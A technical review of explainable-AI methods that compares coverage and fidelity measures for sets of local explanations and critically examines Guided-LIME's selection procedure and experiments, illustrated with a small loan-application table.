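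A different approach is to shrink the table before computing anything. Hanika and colleagues select attributes according to how much of the lattice depends on them. Their relevance score for an attribute m adds up the sizes of all the extents, does the same for the table without m, and takes the relative loss:

r(m) = 1 − (sum of extent sizes without m) / (sum of extent sizes with m).

In the loan table, the sizes of the extents add up to 23. Removing the steady job attribute reduces the sum to 15, so its score is r(a) = 8/23. The other scores are 6/23 for high debt, 4/23 for home ownership and 3/23 for a past default. A past default has the lowest score, so it would be the first attribute to drop. Yet LIME gave it a weight of 0.72 wherever it occurred, higher than any other weight in the table. The score describes the structure of the data and doesn't take the model into account, so anyone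 who uses it to prepare explanations risks discarding the attributes that most influence the model's predictions.

The score is also difficult to use because it requires the lattice that the analyst hoped to avoid. Hanika and colleagues devised an entropy-based approximation that needs only the lattice of the selected columns. They tested it on 2,674 tables of 12 attributes each from a bookmarking website. Its selections scored 0 to 0.12 lower in relevance than those made by adding the most relevant attribute one at a time, while random selections scored 0.09 to 0.6 lower.

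Clustering similar objects before building the lattice can also reduce the number of rows. Kuznetsov and Makhalova list several methods for this, including k-means, which replaces each cluster with its average. The average of rows of yes-or-no attributes seldom contains only yes-or-no values. Hanika and Hirth preferred k-medoids, which represents each cluster by one of its members.

Hanika and Hirth studied the random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree consists of conditions such as "safety is at least medium", which can serve as the attributes of a formal context, so that the lattice describes the distinctions the forest makes. For a table of 1,728 cars and forests of at most ten trees, the lattices had up to 200,000 concepts. They then trained a forest of 100 trees and combined nearly all the remedies. They reduced the cars to 19 cluster centres, kept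 only conditions on the four columns that mattered most to the forest's predictions, split the centres by class and set a minimum support for each class. This left two diagrams of 25 concepts each, small enough to read. They chose the number of centres partly by trial and error, and set the support limits to keep the diagrams manageable.

Removing columns doesn't change whether a rule about the remaining columns holds. Removing rows, however, can create rules that are false in the full table, because the removed rows may include the exceptions. If applications 1, 3 and 4 represented all six, every applicant with a steady job would own a home, and a → b would look like an implication, although its confidence in the full table is 3/5. An analyst who clusters the observations first should therefore check any resulting rule against the full table, which takes one pass through the rows.

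## Coverage and fidelity of a set of explanations

Different methods can choose quite different small sets of explanations from the same table, so comparing them requires measures that apply to any set. Coverage measures how much of the data, or of the model's behaviour, the set addresses, and fidelity measures how closely the set reproduces the model's outputs.

Researchers have worked far more on fidelity than on coverage. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 sources on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly and two measure coverage. Few of the measures have a clear threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues use "coverage" to mean that a method can provide an explanation for everything that needs one, but papers that select a small set of explanations use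 the word in at least three other ways.

### Three things called coverage

Feature coverage, the score that SP-LIME maximizes, is the total importance of the features in the chosen explanations. In the loan example, applications 1 and 5 together reach the maximum of 4.4.

Data coverage counts observations instead. It is the share of observations to which at least one chosen rule or concept applies. For concepts with extents A₁, …, A_K in a table with object set G,

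data coverage = |A₁ ∪ … ∪ A_K| / |G|.

Because the formula takes the union, an observation in several extents counts once. For a rule, the extent is the set of observations that meet its premise. In the loan table, applications 1, 2 and 3 meet the premise b (owns a home), and 4 and 5 meet the premise c (has a past default), so together the two premises cover five of the six applications. But their feature coverage is less than half the maximum, because b and c have a combined importance of only 2.1 out of 4.4.

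Vague rules have high data coverage. A rule with an empty premise applies to everyone and is useless, so data coverage means little without some check that the rules are right. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, built such a check into their definition. An anchor is a rule that explains one prediction by giving conditions that are almost always enough for the model to produce it, whatever the other features are. For a rule A that explains the prediction f(x), they define

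precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for perturbed copies z that meet the conditions in A,

coverage(A) = the probability that a perturbed copy z meets the conditions in A.

The anchors method searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, set at 0.95. To choose a set of K anchors, it uses real data instead of perturbed copies and picks the anchors that together apply to as many validation observations as possible.

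Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations*, define anchors on a fixed table of past cases. In their example, a rejected loan applicant's income and age form an anchor if no accepted applicant has the same income and age. The anchor's coverage is the number of other rejected applicants who match on both.

In this version, a rule can also require an attribute to be absent. Suppose the model rejects applications 4 and 5 and accepts the rest. Then "has a past default" is an anchor for both rejections, "has no past default" is an anchor for all four acceptances, and the two rules cover the whole table without a mistake. The second rule needs a column for "no past default", which the original table lacks. Data coverage therefore depends on both the data and the attributes the analyst allows in the rules.

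A LIME explanation is a list of weights with no premise, so it has no data coverage until someone decides where it applies. One option is to apply it to the most specific formal concept that contains the explained observation. For application 1 this is the concept ab, with extent {1, 2, 3}, and for application 5 it is acd, which contains only application 5. The pair of explanations with full feature coverage then has a data coverage of four out of six. Another option is to use distance. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) describes a method by Li, Cummings and Mintz that counts an observation as covered if it lies within a radius r of the nearest explanation in the set. This count depends on r and on having a sensible distance for the data.

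People who read a LIME explanation have to decide for themselves which other observations it applies to, and they tend to apply it too widely. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw explanations and then predicted the model's output for new observations, but could also answer "I don't know". On the "adult" census data, students who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. Students who had seen one anchor made a prediction in only 43% of cases but were always right. In one task with questions about an image, students with a LIME explanation made predictions far more often than students with no explanation, but a smaller share of their predictions were right (57.5% against 61.5%). On data about released prisoners, though, 98% of the predictions students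 made after one explanation were right with either method.

Within-error coverage takes the model's outputs into account. Let L_ij be the loss when explanation i has to reproduce the model's output for observation j, for instance the absolute difference between the two. Seppäläinen and colleagues define the coverage of a set S, for an error tolerance ε, as the share of observations that at least one explanation in S reproduces within the tolerance:

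C(S, ε) = (number of observations j with min_{i∈S} L_ij ≤ ε) / n.

Suppose that the explanations of applications 1 and 5 have these errors on the six applications:

| Application | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of explanation 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Error of explanation 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| **Smaller error** | **0.02** | **0.02** | **0.20** | **0.15** | **0.04** | **0.30** |

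With ε = 0.1, the set covers applications 1, 2 and 5, which is half the table. The same two explanations have a feature coverage of 100%, a data coverage of 67% if we use the concepts above, and a within-error coverage of 50%. If a paper reports "coverage" without a formula, it could be any of these three measures.

Coverage depends heavily on the tolerance. Raising ε to 0.2 increases coverage to five out of six, and raising it to 0.3 covers all six. Seppäläinen and colleagues note that a suitable value depends on the task and the data. By default, they set ε at the 30th percentile of the black-box model's losses on its own training data. This gives a reasonable scale for each task, but 90% coverage may then mean much closer agreement on one data set than on another.

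### Fidelity near one observation

Coverage with a tolerance is already partly a measure of fidelity. The usual measures of fidelity have no cut-off and average the disagreement between the surrogate and the model over some collection of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes that collection part of the definition. For a surrogate g fitted near an observation x₀, and a distribution μ of inputs on which the two should agree, the disagreement is

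D_μ(g, f) = the average of (g(X) − f(X))², for inputs X drawn from μ.

Lower disagreement means higher fidelity. LIME's loss has the same form, except that it weights perturbed copies of the observation by their proximity to it. A surrogate can be fitted on one distribution and evaluated on another, and its fidelity can differ considerably between distributions.

Burger demonstrated this with a small neural network trained on 2,000 artificial points in two interlocking half-moons. He chose 50 locations where the network was almost undecided, fitted a logistic surrogate around each, and measured the disagreement between surrogate and network on 4,500 fresh points per location. The mean squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the location. This innermost region held only 4.3% of the points, so it had little effect on the overall average.

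He also compared each surrogate with a much cruder reference r, a constant equal to the network's average output in the neighbourhood. His skill score is

skill = 1 − D_μ(g, f) / D_μ(r, f),

which is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for a surrogate no better than the constant. Average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the location. Most of the surrogates' success therefore came from points some way from the one they were supposed to explain. The locations all lay near the decision boundary, where a fit is likely to be hardest, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.

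Other papers measure fidelity on other inputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) generates 50,000 synthetic points within a fixed radius and reports the square root of the mean squared disagreement. Synthetic points are easy to generate, but some may be impossible. When Burger added random noise to five numerical columns of the census data, 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Most people have zero for both, so symmetric noise makes each value negative half the time and at least one of them negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better. With a different choice of columns, which left out capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampler broke a constraint in only 0.2% of cases. Fidelity on synthetic points can therefore partly reflect how the surrogate performs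 on people who could not exist, to an extent that depends on the table.

Some fidelity measures do not need a surrogate that produces outputs. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists four from an earlier review, including region perturbation and infidelity. These alter parts of the input and compare the change in the model's output with the change expected from the weights. The word-removal test that van der Linden and colleagues used against SP-LIME's importance score is of the same kind.

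### Fidelity of a set depends on who gets which explanation

For a set of explanations, someone also has to decide which explanation to use for each observation. Write α(j) for the explanation assigned to observation j. The loss of the set is then

L(S, α) = (1/n) Σ_j L_{α(j), j}.

Seppäläinen and colleagues call this quantity "fidelity", although, as they admit, lower values are then better. There are three common assignment rules.

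The first rule gives every observation its own explanation. This measures the full set of local explanations, a useful benchmark for a small set. It cannot measure the small set, because most observations have no explanation of their own in it.

Another rule assigns each observation the explanation of the nearest explained observation. In the loan table, distance can be the number of attributes on which two applications differ. Applications 2, 3 and 6 are closer to application 1, and application 4 is closer to application 5. The errors are 0.02, 0.02, 0.35, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.30, with a mean of about 0.15.

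The remaining rule assigns each observation the explanation that, in hindsight, reproduces its output best. Application 3 switches to the explanation of application 5, so its error falls from 0.35 to 0.20 and the mean error falls to about 0.12. The formula for within-error coverage uses the same rule when it takes the minimum over S.

Choosing the best explanation for each observation in hindsight, once the model's output is known, can make a set of explanations look more faithful than it is. For example, suppose five "explanations" ignore the applicant and always give the outputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every probability lies within 0.1 of one of them. With ε = 0.1, these five constants therefore have a within-error coverage of 100% for any model that outputs a probability, and their mean error is at most 0.1, which beats the two real explanations in the loan example. If the model outputs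 only "accept" or "reject", two constants are enough for a perfect score. Real explanations benefit from the same effect. The more explanations a set contains, the more likely it is that one of them matches a given output by chance, and adding an explanation can never increase the hindsight loss.

This rule also can't be used to predict the model's output for a new observation, because finding the best explanation requires that output. A lender who has already queried the model could pick the explanation that matches its output, but that match would not be evidence that the explanation is right.

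For new data, Seppäläinen and colleagues use a compromise. They record which explanation in the set is best for each training observation, then give each new observation the explanation recorded for the closest training observation. Suppose a seventh applicant has a steady job, a home and high debt, like application 3. The nearest explained application is number 1, but the seventh applicant gets the explanation of application 5, because it fitted application 3 better. This method chooses explanations using only the known outputs of the training data, so the error on new observations is a fair test.

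On the census data, Seppäläinen and colleagues found that even the complete sets of local explanations had a higher loss on new observations than a single linear model for everyone, although the local explanations had the lower loss on the training data. A likely reason is that a neighbour's explanation fits a new observation less well than one made for that observation.

Applying a single local explanation to every observation is riskier still. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin simulated a user who does this with LIME, on three tabular datasets and three types of model. The user predicted the model's class correctly in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the dataset and model. A user who applied anchors only where their conditions held was right in 93% to nearly 100% of the predictions they made, but made no prediction for most observations.

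### Whether coverage implies fidelity

High feature coverage doesn't imply high fidelity, because it is calculated without comparing an explanation with the model's output on another observation. The explanations of applications 1 and 5 include every feature and still miss the output for application 6 by 0.30. High fidelity doesn't require high feature coverage either. If the model rejects exactly the applicants with a past default, that one feature is enough to reproduce every decision in the table, though it accounts for only 1.2 of the total importance of 4.4.

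Data coverage indicates fidelity only when the rules also have high precision. If a set of anchors applies to 80% of observations and is right for 95% of those, it reproduces the model's class for at least 76% of all observations. It may not reproduce the model's probabilities. A model that gives one applicant a 51% chance of repaying and another a 99% chance may accept both, and a rule that correctly predicts acceptance doesn't show the difference. Anchors have to meet their precision threshold only on perturbed copies of observations, so their precision on real observations could be lower.

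Within-error coverage has the closest connection to fidelity. If the loss can't exceed 1, as with the absolute difference between two probabilities, each covered observation contributes at most ε to the total loss and each uncovered one at most 1. The mean hindsight loss is therefore at most

C·ε + (1 − C).

With 95% coverage at a tolerance of 0.1, the mean loss is at most 0.145. With 50% coverage, as in the loan example, the bound is 0.55, far above the actual 0.12. When the model predicts an amount of money, the loss may have no upper limit. A set could then cover 99% of observations and still have a very large mean loss because of the remaining 1%.

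In the other direction, each uncovered observation has a loss above ε, so the share of uncovered observations cannot exceed the mean loss divided by ε. If the mean loss is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.1, coverage is at least 90%. When the mean loss is close to the tolerance, the bound guarantees little or no coverage. For example, a second set of explanations for the loan table might miss every output by 0.11. Its mean error would be lower than the 0.12 of the explanations of applications 1 and 5, but its coverage at ε = 0.1 would be zero, compared with 50% for theirs. A reader who wants a rough idea of every decision would still prefer the second set, while one who wants some explanations to be dependable would prefer the first, provided there was a way to tell which observations it covers.

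All these bounds hold for the hindsight rule. If each observation gets the nearest explanation instead, the loss can be higher. High within-error coverage does not limit this loss, because a set may contain a good explanation for an applicant who has no way to find it.

### Accuracy and stability are separate matters

Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the model, while accuracy measures how well predictions match what really happened, such as whether a borrower repaid. A faithful explanation of a bad model reproduces the model's mistakes, which is what someone looking for those mistakes wants.

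*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can closely match a good model's outputs and still predict the true values much less accurately than the model does. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate had high fidelity, accounting for 92% of the variance in those outputs. On the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, where 1 is perfect prediction, but the surrogate had only 0.67. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the true costs scored 0.78, so the surrogate had lost the part of the network's behaviour that made the network more accurate than a simple model.

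In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in areas with middling incomes. A linear surrogate was about equally faithful to the network in those areas and in the richest areas, which the network had not seen in training. But the surrogate predicted true prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the richest ones. Eshbaugh fitted one surrogate to each network rather than a set of local ones, but the distinction between copying a model and predicting the world applies to both.

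An explanation can also be faithful without being stable. Burger measured both properties on 250 explanations of a random forest trained on the census data. He fitted each surrogate to real records near the observation, then fitted it again to a fresh draw from the same records. The feature with the largest weight changed in 8% of cases, and in 20% when he shuffled each column to break the links between features. The mean squared disagreement with the forest, measured on the 50 nearest unseen records, was between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout. Two surrogates that copy the model equally well could therefore give an applicant different main reasons for a decision.

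With LIME's own sampler, both properties changed. The top feature differed from the one in the original fit in 90% of cases, and the disagreement rose to 0.017. LIME's sampler differs from the others in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the changes. Burger recommends reporting fidelity, stability and the validity of the perturbed data separately, because combining them into one score would require a judgement about their relative importance.

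A measure's name does not always show which property it captures. Seppäläinen and colleagues report an "instability" that averages the loss of each observation's explanation on its five nearest neighbours. This is closer to a measure of fidelity over a slightly wider area, because the formula never compares two explanations with each other. Two neighbours' explanations can have quite different weights, and the instability will still be low if each explanation fits the other neighbour's output.

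### Why calibration error is not fidelity

Sangroya, Rastogi and colleagues used a different method, calibration, to measure how close their explanations in *Guided-LIME* were to the black-box model. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the loan decisions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct.

To measure this, the analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin B_m, acc(B_m) is the share of predictions that are correct and conf(B_m) is the average confidence. With n predictions in total,

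expected calibration error = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

maximum calibration error = the largest |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)| in any bin.

If a bin contains 100 predictions made with 90% confidence and 80 of them are correct, its error is 0.10. The expected calibration error is the average of the bins' errors, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

Sangroya and colleagues hypothesized that, of two surrogates, the one whose expected calibration error is closer to the black-box model's also approximates the model more closely. A simple example refutes this. If half the observations have positive labels, a perfect classifier that gives positive observations a probability of 1 and negative ones a probability of 0 has zero calibration error, because it is always fully confident and always right. A surrogate that gives every observation a probability of 0.5 has a confidence of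 50% and is right half the time, so its expected and maximum calibration errors are also zero. Yet its output differs from the classifier's by 0.5 on every observation.

Conversely, a surrogate that copies the model almost exactly can have a very different calibration error. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.69 to half of the observations, all of which have positive labels, and 0.71 to the other half, of which 40% have positive labels. With a bin boundary at 0.7, the two halves fall into separate bins, each with an error of 0.31, so the expected calibration error is 0.31. A surrogate that outputs 0.70 for every observation is never more than 0.01 away from the model. But all its predictions fall into one bin, where the average confidence is 0.70 and 70% of the labels are positive, so its calibration error is zero.

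Both examples work because calibration error compares each model with the true labels and averages over large groups. It never compares the surrogate's output with the model's output for the same observation. The absolute value in the formula also removes the direction of the error, so an overconfident model and an underconfident surrogate can get the same score.

A large difference in calibration error proves that the two sets of outputs differ somewhere but, as the second example shows, not by how much. A small difference doesn't prove that the outputs are close. Sangroya and colleagues mention Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, as an alternative. Averaged over observations, it would have been the better choice. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, for the perfect classifier and the constant 0.5, and zero for identical outputs.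 It requires no true labels, only the outputs of the model and the surrogate, which are already needed to compute the two calibration errors.

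## How Guided-LIME chooses observations and how it was tested

Guided-LIME grew out of work at TCS Innovation Labs, a research group of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services. In *Using Formal Concept Analysis to Explain Black Box Deep Learning Classification Models* (2019), Sangroya, Anantaram and colleagues used concept lattices to explain a neural network that predicts diabetes. They trained the network on 540 patients and tested it on 150. To get yes-or-no attributes, they divided measurements such as blood pressure and body mass index into ranges based on medical opinion. They built one lattice from the training patients with diabetes and another from those without.

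The two lattices can classify patients by themselves. The method compares a new patient's attributes with the intents in each lattice, ignoring any intent that is contained in an intent of the other lattice. If only one lattice has a match, the patient is assigned that lattice's class. The lattices classified 73% of the test patients correctly, compared with 70% for the neural network. To explain a prediction, the algorithm changes one feature at a time and records whether the class changes. By this measure, blood pressure mattered most when the outcome was diabetes, and body mass index when it was not.

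However, the algorithm gives the changed patients only to the lattices, not to the neural network, so its explanations describe the lattices and apply to the network only where the two behave alike. The lattices recognised 90% of the patients with diabetes and the network only 63%, so they disagreed on at least 27% of those patients. The published list of rules also contains a mistake, because the rule that predicts diabetes from blood pressure, age and body mass index appears twice, once with 41 patients and once with 178.

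Sangroya and colleagues published Guided-LIME in 2020. It uses the lattice only to help choose which observations to explain. LIME then produces the explanations by querying the model.

### From a table to a shortlist

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Binarize the training data. Sangroya and colleagues did this in what they call an ad hoc way, and suggest ChiMerge as a more formal alternative.
2. Build the concept lattice of the binarized table. They used ConExp (Concept Explorer), a program from the early 2000s.
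3. Extract rules from the lattice and rank them. The authors call these implication rules but allow them to have exceptions, which makes them association rules.
4. Keep the top k rules.
5. Check every observation against every remaining rule, record a pass or a fail, and rank the observations by the results.
6. Take the highest-ranked observations for each rule, then use coverage and redundancy to decide which of them to keep.
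7. Run SP-LIME on the observations that remain.

Steps 1 to 6 use only the table. Step 7 uses the black-box model and runs SP-LIME as usual, but with fewer candidates.

The loan table has two basic implications. Applications 1, 2 and 3 are examples of the first, b → a (home owners have steady jobs). Applications 4 and 5 are examples of the second, c → d (applicants with past defaults have high debt). If the method keeps one observation per implication, it might choose applications 1 and 5. LIME then runs twice instead of six times. With 5,000 perturbed copies per run, it queries the model 10,000 times instead of 30,000.

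The shortlist, applications 1 and 5, reaches the maximum feature coverage of 4.4 by SP-LIME's own measure, and it is the same pair that SP-LIME picked from all six applications. Any example of b → a covers all four features when paired with any example of c → d. Six of the 15 possible pairs do this, so two applications picked at random would cover all four features 40% of the time.

The method can never choose application 6, because the applicant has neither a home nor a past default and so meets neither premise. The explanations of 1 and 5 also reproduced this application's output less accurately than any other application's, with an error of 0.30. The numbers are invented, but the method always excludes an observation that meets no premise, because it is not an example of any rule. The table's columns determine which observations this affects. If the table also had a column for "no high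 debt", the implication "no high debt → steady job" would hold, with applications 1, 2 and 6 as examples.

A shortlist also changes SP-LIME's importance scores, because SP-LIME calculates them from the explanations it is given. With all six explanations, a steady job scores 1.5 and a past default 1.2. With only applications 1 and 5, a past default scores √0.72 = 0.85 and a steady job √0.70 = 0.84, so the order reverses. This makes no difference when the budget is two and the shortlist has only two applications, but with a longer shortlist the scores would influence which explanations the reader sees. The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee is also now relative to the best set on the shortlist, which may be much worse than the best set in the data.

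Sangroya and colleagues give several reasons for improving on SP-LIME, but Guided-LIME does not address all of them. They point out that a greedy algorithm may miss the optimal set, yet Guided-LIME uses the same greedy algorithm. They also object that LIME ignores correlations between features when it generates perturbed copies, and Guided-LIME generates them the same way. Knab and colleagues list Guided-LIME among the variants that change how LIME generates copies, although it changes only which rows LIME explains. The word "sampling" may have caused this confusion, since it can mean either choosing rows of data or generating copies of one row.

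### What the description leaves open

Anyone who wanted to reimplement Guided-LIME would have to fill in several details:

- the thresholds for binarization, and what to do with categories such as occupation, since the published algorithm mentions only numeric features
- the value of k, which the authors say they determined empirically for each domain
- how many observations to take from each rule, a number for which the algorithm also uses the letter k
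- how to rank the rules, since the authors mention confidence in one place and coverage and redundancy in another
- whether an observation passes a rule if it does not meet the premise
- how to test for redundancy
- how many observations go to SP-LIME, and how many explanations it should pick.

Whether rules are ranked by confidence or by support matters even with six rows. Suppose k is 2 and the candidates are b → a, c → d and the association rule a → b (people with steady jobs own homes). Ranking by confidence selects b → a and c → d, which have no exceptions, over a → b, which has a confidence of 0.6. Ranking by support selects b → a and a → b, with 3/6 each, over c → d, with 2/6. But b → a and a → b have the same three examples, applications 1, 2 and 3. None of these applicants has a past default, so the explanations could not show that feature, which has the largest weight in the table.

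The pass-or-fail step can also go wrong. If observations that don't meet the premise count as passing, all six applications pass both b → a and c → d, and the ranking is a six-way tie. The same would happen with exact implications in any table, however large. Adding a → b, which has exceptions, breaks the tie but does not give a useful ranking:

| Application | Rules passed, out of b → a, c → d and a → b | Rules of which it is an example |
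|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |

Application 4 ties for first place partly because the applicant has no steady job and so cannot violate a → b. Application 5 is a real example of c → d, but it ranks no higher than application 6, which is not a real example of any rule. Counting only real examples gives a more sensible order. Even then, three similar home owners take the top three places, so the method has to take observations from each rule separately.

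The redundancy test is the hardest part to reconstruct. Tata Consultancy Services' US patent application for the method, *Method and System for Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), describes the test as avoiding observations with similar explanations. But an observation has no explanation until LIME has run on it, and the shortlist is meant to avoid running LIME on every observation. The filing also states that the selection ignores the model; if so, it can't depend on explanations of the model. A workable interpretation is that the test compares attributes. It would then drop application 2, for example, because its row is identical to application 1's.

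A patent examiner also objected to the vagueness, in an October 2025 decision reproduced on Prosecution Insights' page *Method and System for Explainable Machine Learning*. The examiner wrote that the application gives no standard for judging when explanations are "similar" or features are "noisy". The objection to "noisy" seems weaker, because the application describes the noisy features as artificial ones with random values. The examiner accepted that the combination of steps was not obvious from earlier work, but also rejected the claims as an abstract idea that a person could carry out with pencil and paper. None of these objections concerns how well the method works. The company responded in January 2026, and the case was still open in late May.

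### The assumptions behind the method

Sangroya and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it depends on three assumptions:

- A set of observations that is varied in its attributes will also be varied in its explanations.
- Observations that follow the top rules represent the data as a whole.
- Running LIME on fewer observations saves more time than the lattice takes.

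The assumption that varied data gives varied explanations is partly reasonable. If two applicants have identical features, the model treats them identically and LIME should give them nearly the same explanation, so there is little reason to explain both. But applicants with different features may also have the same explanation, depending on the model.

Suppose a lender has two models trained on the same loan table. One rejects anyone with a past default, so it rejects applications 4 and 5. The other rejects anyone who owns a home and has high debt, so it rejects only application 3. Guided-LIME produces the same shortlist for both models because it never queries a model while making the list.

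For the default model, applications 1 and 5 are a good choice, since the explanation of application 5 puts all its weight on the past default. For the mortgage model, every weight in both explanations is zero. Applicant 1 has no high debt and applicant 5 has no home, so the model accepts them whichever attributes LIME removes. Only the explanation of application 3 shows that home ownership and high debt matter. SP-LIME would find it immediately if it started from all six applications, because no other explanation has a nonzero weight. Guided-LIME would find it only if it happened to choose application 3, rather than 1 or 2, as its example of b → a.

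Sangroya and colleagues argue that Guided-LIME is still model-agnostic because the extra step only makes the choice of observations more systematic. The method does work with any model, but the observations it chooses may suit some models badly. SP-LIME on the full data is also model-agnostic, but unlike Guided-LIME, it adapts its choice to the model, because the choice depends on the explanations.

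Because the selection doesn't depend on the model, an analyst can build the lattice and make the shortlist once, then reuse the shortlist for every model trained on the same table. Readers can also compare several models on the same observations.

Another way to take the model into account is to add its output to the table as a column. This takes only one query per observation, so 10,000 observations need as many queries as two runs of LIME. With the mortgage model, the new column would produce the implication "rejected → steady job, owns home, high debt", whose only example is application 3. In the group's 2019 rules, the conclusion was the patient's actual diagnosis, not the network's prediction.

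Whether rule-following observations are representative also depends on what the reader wants to know. Rules with many examples describe common patterns, so their examples help show how the model treats typical cases, but they help less with finding faults. If 5,000 loan applicants meet the premise of a rule with 98% confidence, 100 of them break the rule. Those 100 rank lower, so LIME is less likely to explain them. Yet they may be the applicants the model gets wrong if it has learned to rely on the same pattern.

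Binarization also makes the shortlist less representative in another way. Iris, one of the tables in the experiments, has four measurements for each of 150 flowers. With one threshold per measurement, these become four yes-or-no columns, which allow only 16 different rows, so each row represents at least nine flowers on average. The method cannot distinguish flowers in the same row, even if one is typical of its species and the model almost assigned the other to a different species. The explanations for two such flowers may be quite different.

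As for the cost, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists nearly every step of a LIME run as potentially slow. Let t be the time for one run, n the number of observations, m the number on the shortlist and T the time needed to make the shortlist. Guided-LIME is then faster than SP-LIME on the full data when

T < (n − m) · t.

At 3 seconds per run, explaining every observation takes 7.5 minutes for the 150 flowers, 15 minutes for a table of 303 heart patients and 25 hours for a census table of 30,000 people, so only the census table leaves much time to save. It has 14 features, and if each became a single yes-or-no column, the lattice would have at most 16,384 concepts, which a computer can list quickly. If every occupation and country had its own column, the lattice could be far larger. Guided-LIME could plausibly save substantial time on the census table, but Sangroya and colleagues report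 no running times for any part of the method.

But a random shortlist of the same size reduces the number of explanations just as much, and it takes almost no time to make. So the lattice is worth building only if it produces a better shortlist.

### The noise-feature test

Sangroya and colleagues did compare Guided-LIME with random shortlists. Their baseline, which they call random SP-LIME, runs the same submodular pick on randomly chosen candidates. They used three public tables:

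- Iris has 150 flowers of three species.
- Heart Disease has 303 patients, with and without the disease.
- Adult has census data on people with higher and lower incomes. The authors give its size as 30,000 in one place and 48,000 in another.

The black-box model was always a random forest with the default settings of the Python library scikit-learn. The paper presents the method as particularly useful for deep neural networks, for which explaining every observation takes a lot of computation, but it reports no test on one.

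In their first experiment, they added artificial features with random values, one for every four original features, and trained the forests on the enlarged tables. They reasoned that a good explanation should not give noise a prominent place, so they counted how often an artificial feature came first or second in an explanation. Over 100 runs, they found fewer artificial features in these places with Guided-LIME than with random SP-LIME on all three tables. The results appear only as bar charts, without error bars.

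The measure that the authors call the false discovery rate is a count. A false discovery rate is normally the number of false discoveries divided by the total number of discoveries. Without that division, the method that produces fewer explanations has an advantage. If 5 of 20 Guided-LIME explanations and 15 of 100 random SP-LIME explanations had noise in first place, Guided-LIME would have the lower count but the higher rate, 25% against 15%. The charts' scales go up to at least 20, and an explanation can have only one feature in first place, so the bars must be totals over many explanations. The authors do not give the number of explanations for either method.

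It is also unclear which artificial features they counted. Their sample explanation for Heart Disease contains four, but the labels on all three charts refer only to artificial feature 1.

A more basic problem is that an explanation can be correct even if it includes noise. With its default settings, a scikit-learn forest grows each tree until it fits its training data as closely as it can, so it probably uses some of the random columns. A faithful explanation should then show them. In the experiment with simulated users, Ribeiro and colleagues added artificial features so that explanations could reveal which forests relied on them. They counted an explanation that showed such a feature as a success, whereas Sangroya and colleagues counted it as a failure. To tell faithful explanations from mistaken ones, Sangroya and colleagues would have had to measure how much each forest used the artificial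 features.

### The calibration test

The second experiment measured how close each surrogate's calibration error was to the forest's. The authors ran it with and without the artificial features. When they left these features out, they also tested LIME on all the data, which they call Full-LIME. The table below gives the expected calibration errors, with each surrogate's distance from the forest's value in brackets.

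| Data | Forest | Guided-LIME | Random SP-LIME | Full-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, with noise | 0.061 | 0.065 (0.004) | 0.041 (0.020) | – |
| Heart Disease, with noise | 0.149 | 0.167 (0.018) | 0.216 (0.067) | – |
| Iris, with noise | 0.106 | 0.042 (0.064) | 0.033 (0.073) | – |
| Adult, no noise | 0.056 | 0.065 (0.009) | 0.041 (0.015) | 0.059 (0.003) |
| Heart Disease, no noise | 0.125 | 0.165 (0.040) | 0.169 (0.044) | 0.136 (0.011) |
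| Iris, no noise | 0.038 | 0.006 (0.032) | 0.080 (0.042) | 0.031 (0.007) |

Guided-LIME is closer to the forest than random SP-LIME in all six comparisons. Full-LIME is closer still in all three cases where the authors tested it.

Guided-LIME won all six comparisons, but they come from only three tables, each used twice. If the two methods were equally good, Guided-LIME would still win on all three tables in one out of eight such experiments. Some margins are also small. On Heart Disease without noise, the two methods' distances differ by 0.004, and with 303 patients, one more correct prediction changes overall accuracy by 0.003. On Iris, the margins are 0.009 and 0.010, and one flower out of 150 changes accuracy by 0.007. Only Heart Disease with noise has a clear margin, 0.049. Adult has enough rows to make its differences of 0.006 and 0.016 more meaningful, but a different random shortlist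 might have given a different result. The authors don't report how much the figures vary from run to run.

The maximum calibration errors look like this:

| Data | Forest | Guided-LIME | Random SP-LIME | Full-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, with noise | 0.187 | 0.372 (0.185) | 0.428 (0.241) | – |
| Heart Disease, with noise | 0.428 | 0.485 (0.057) | 0.326 (0.102) | – |
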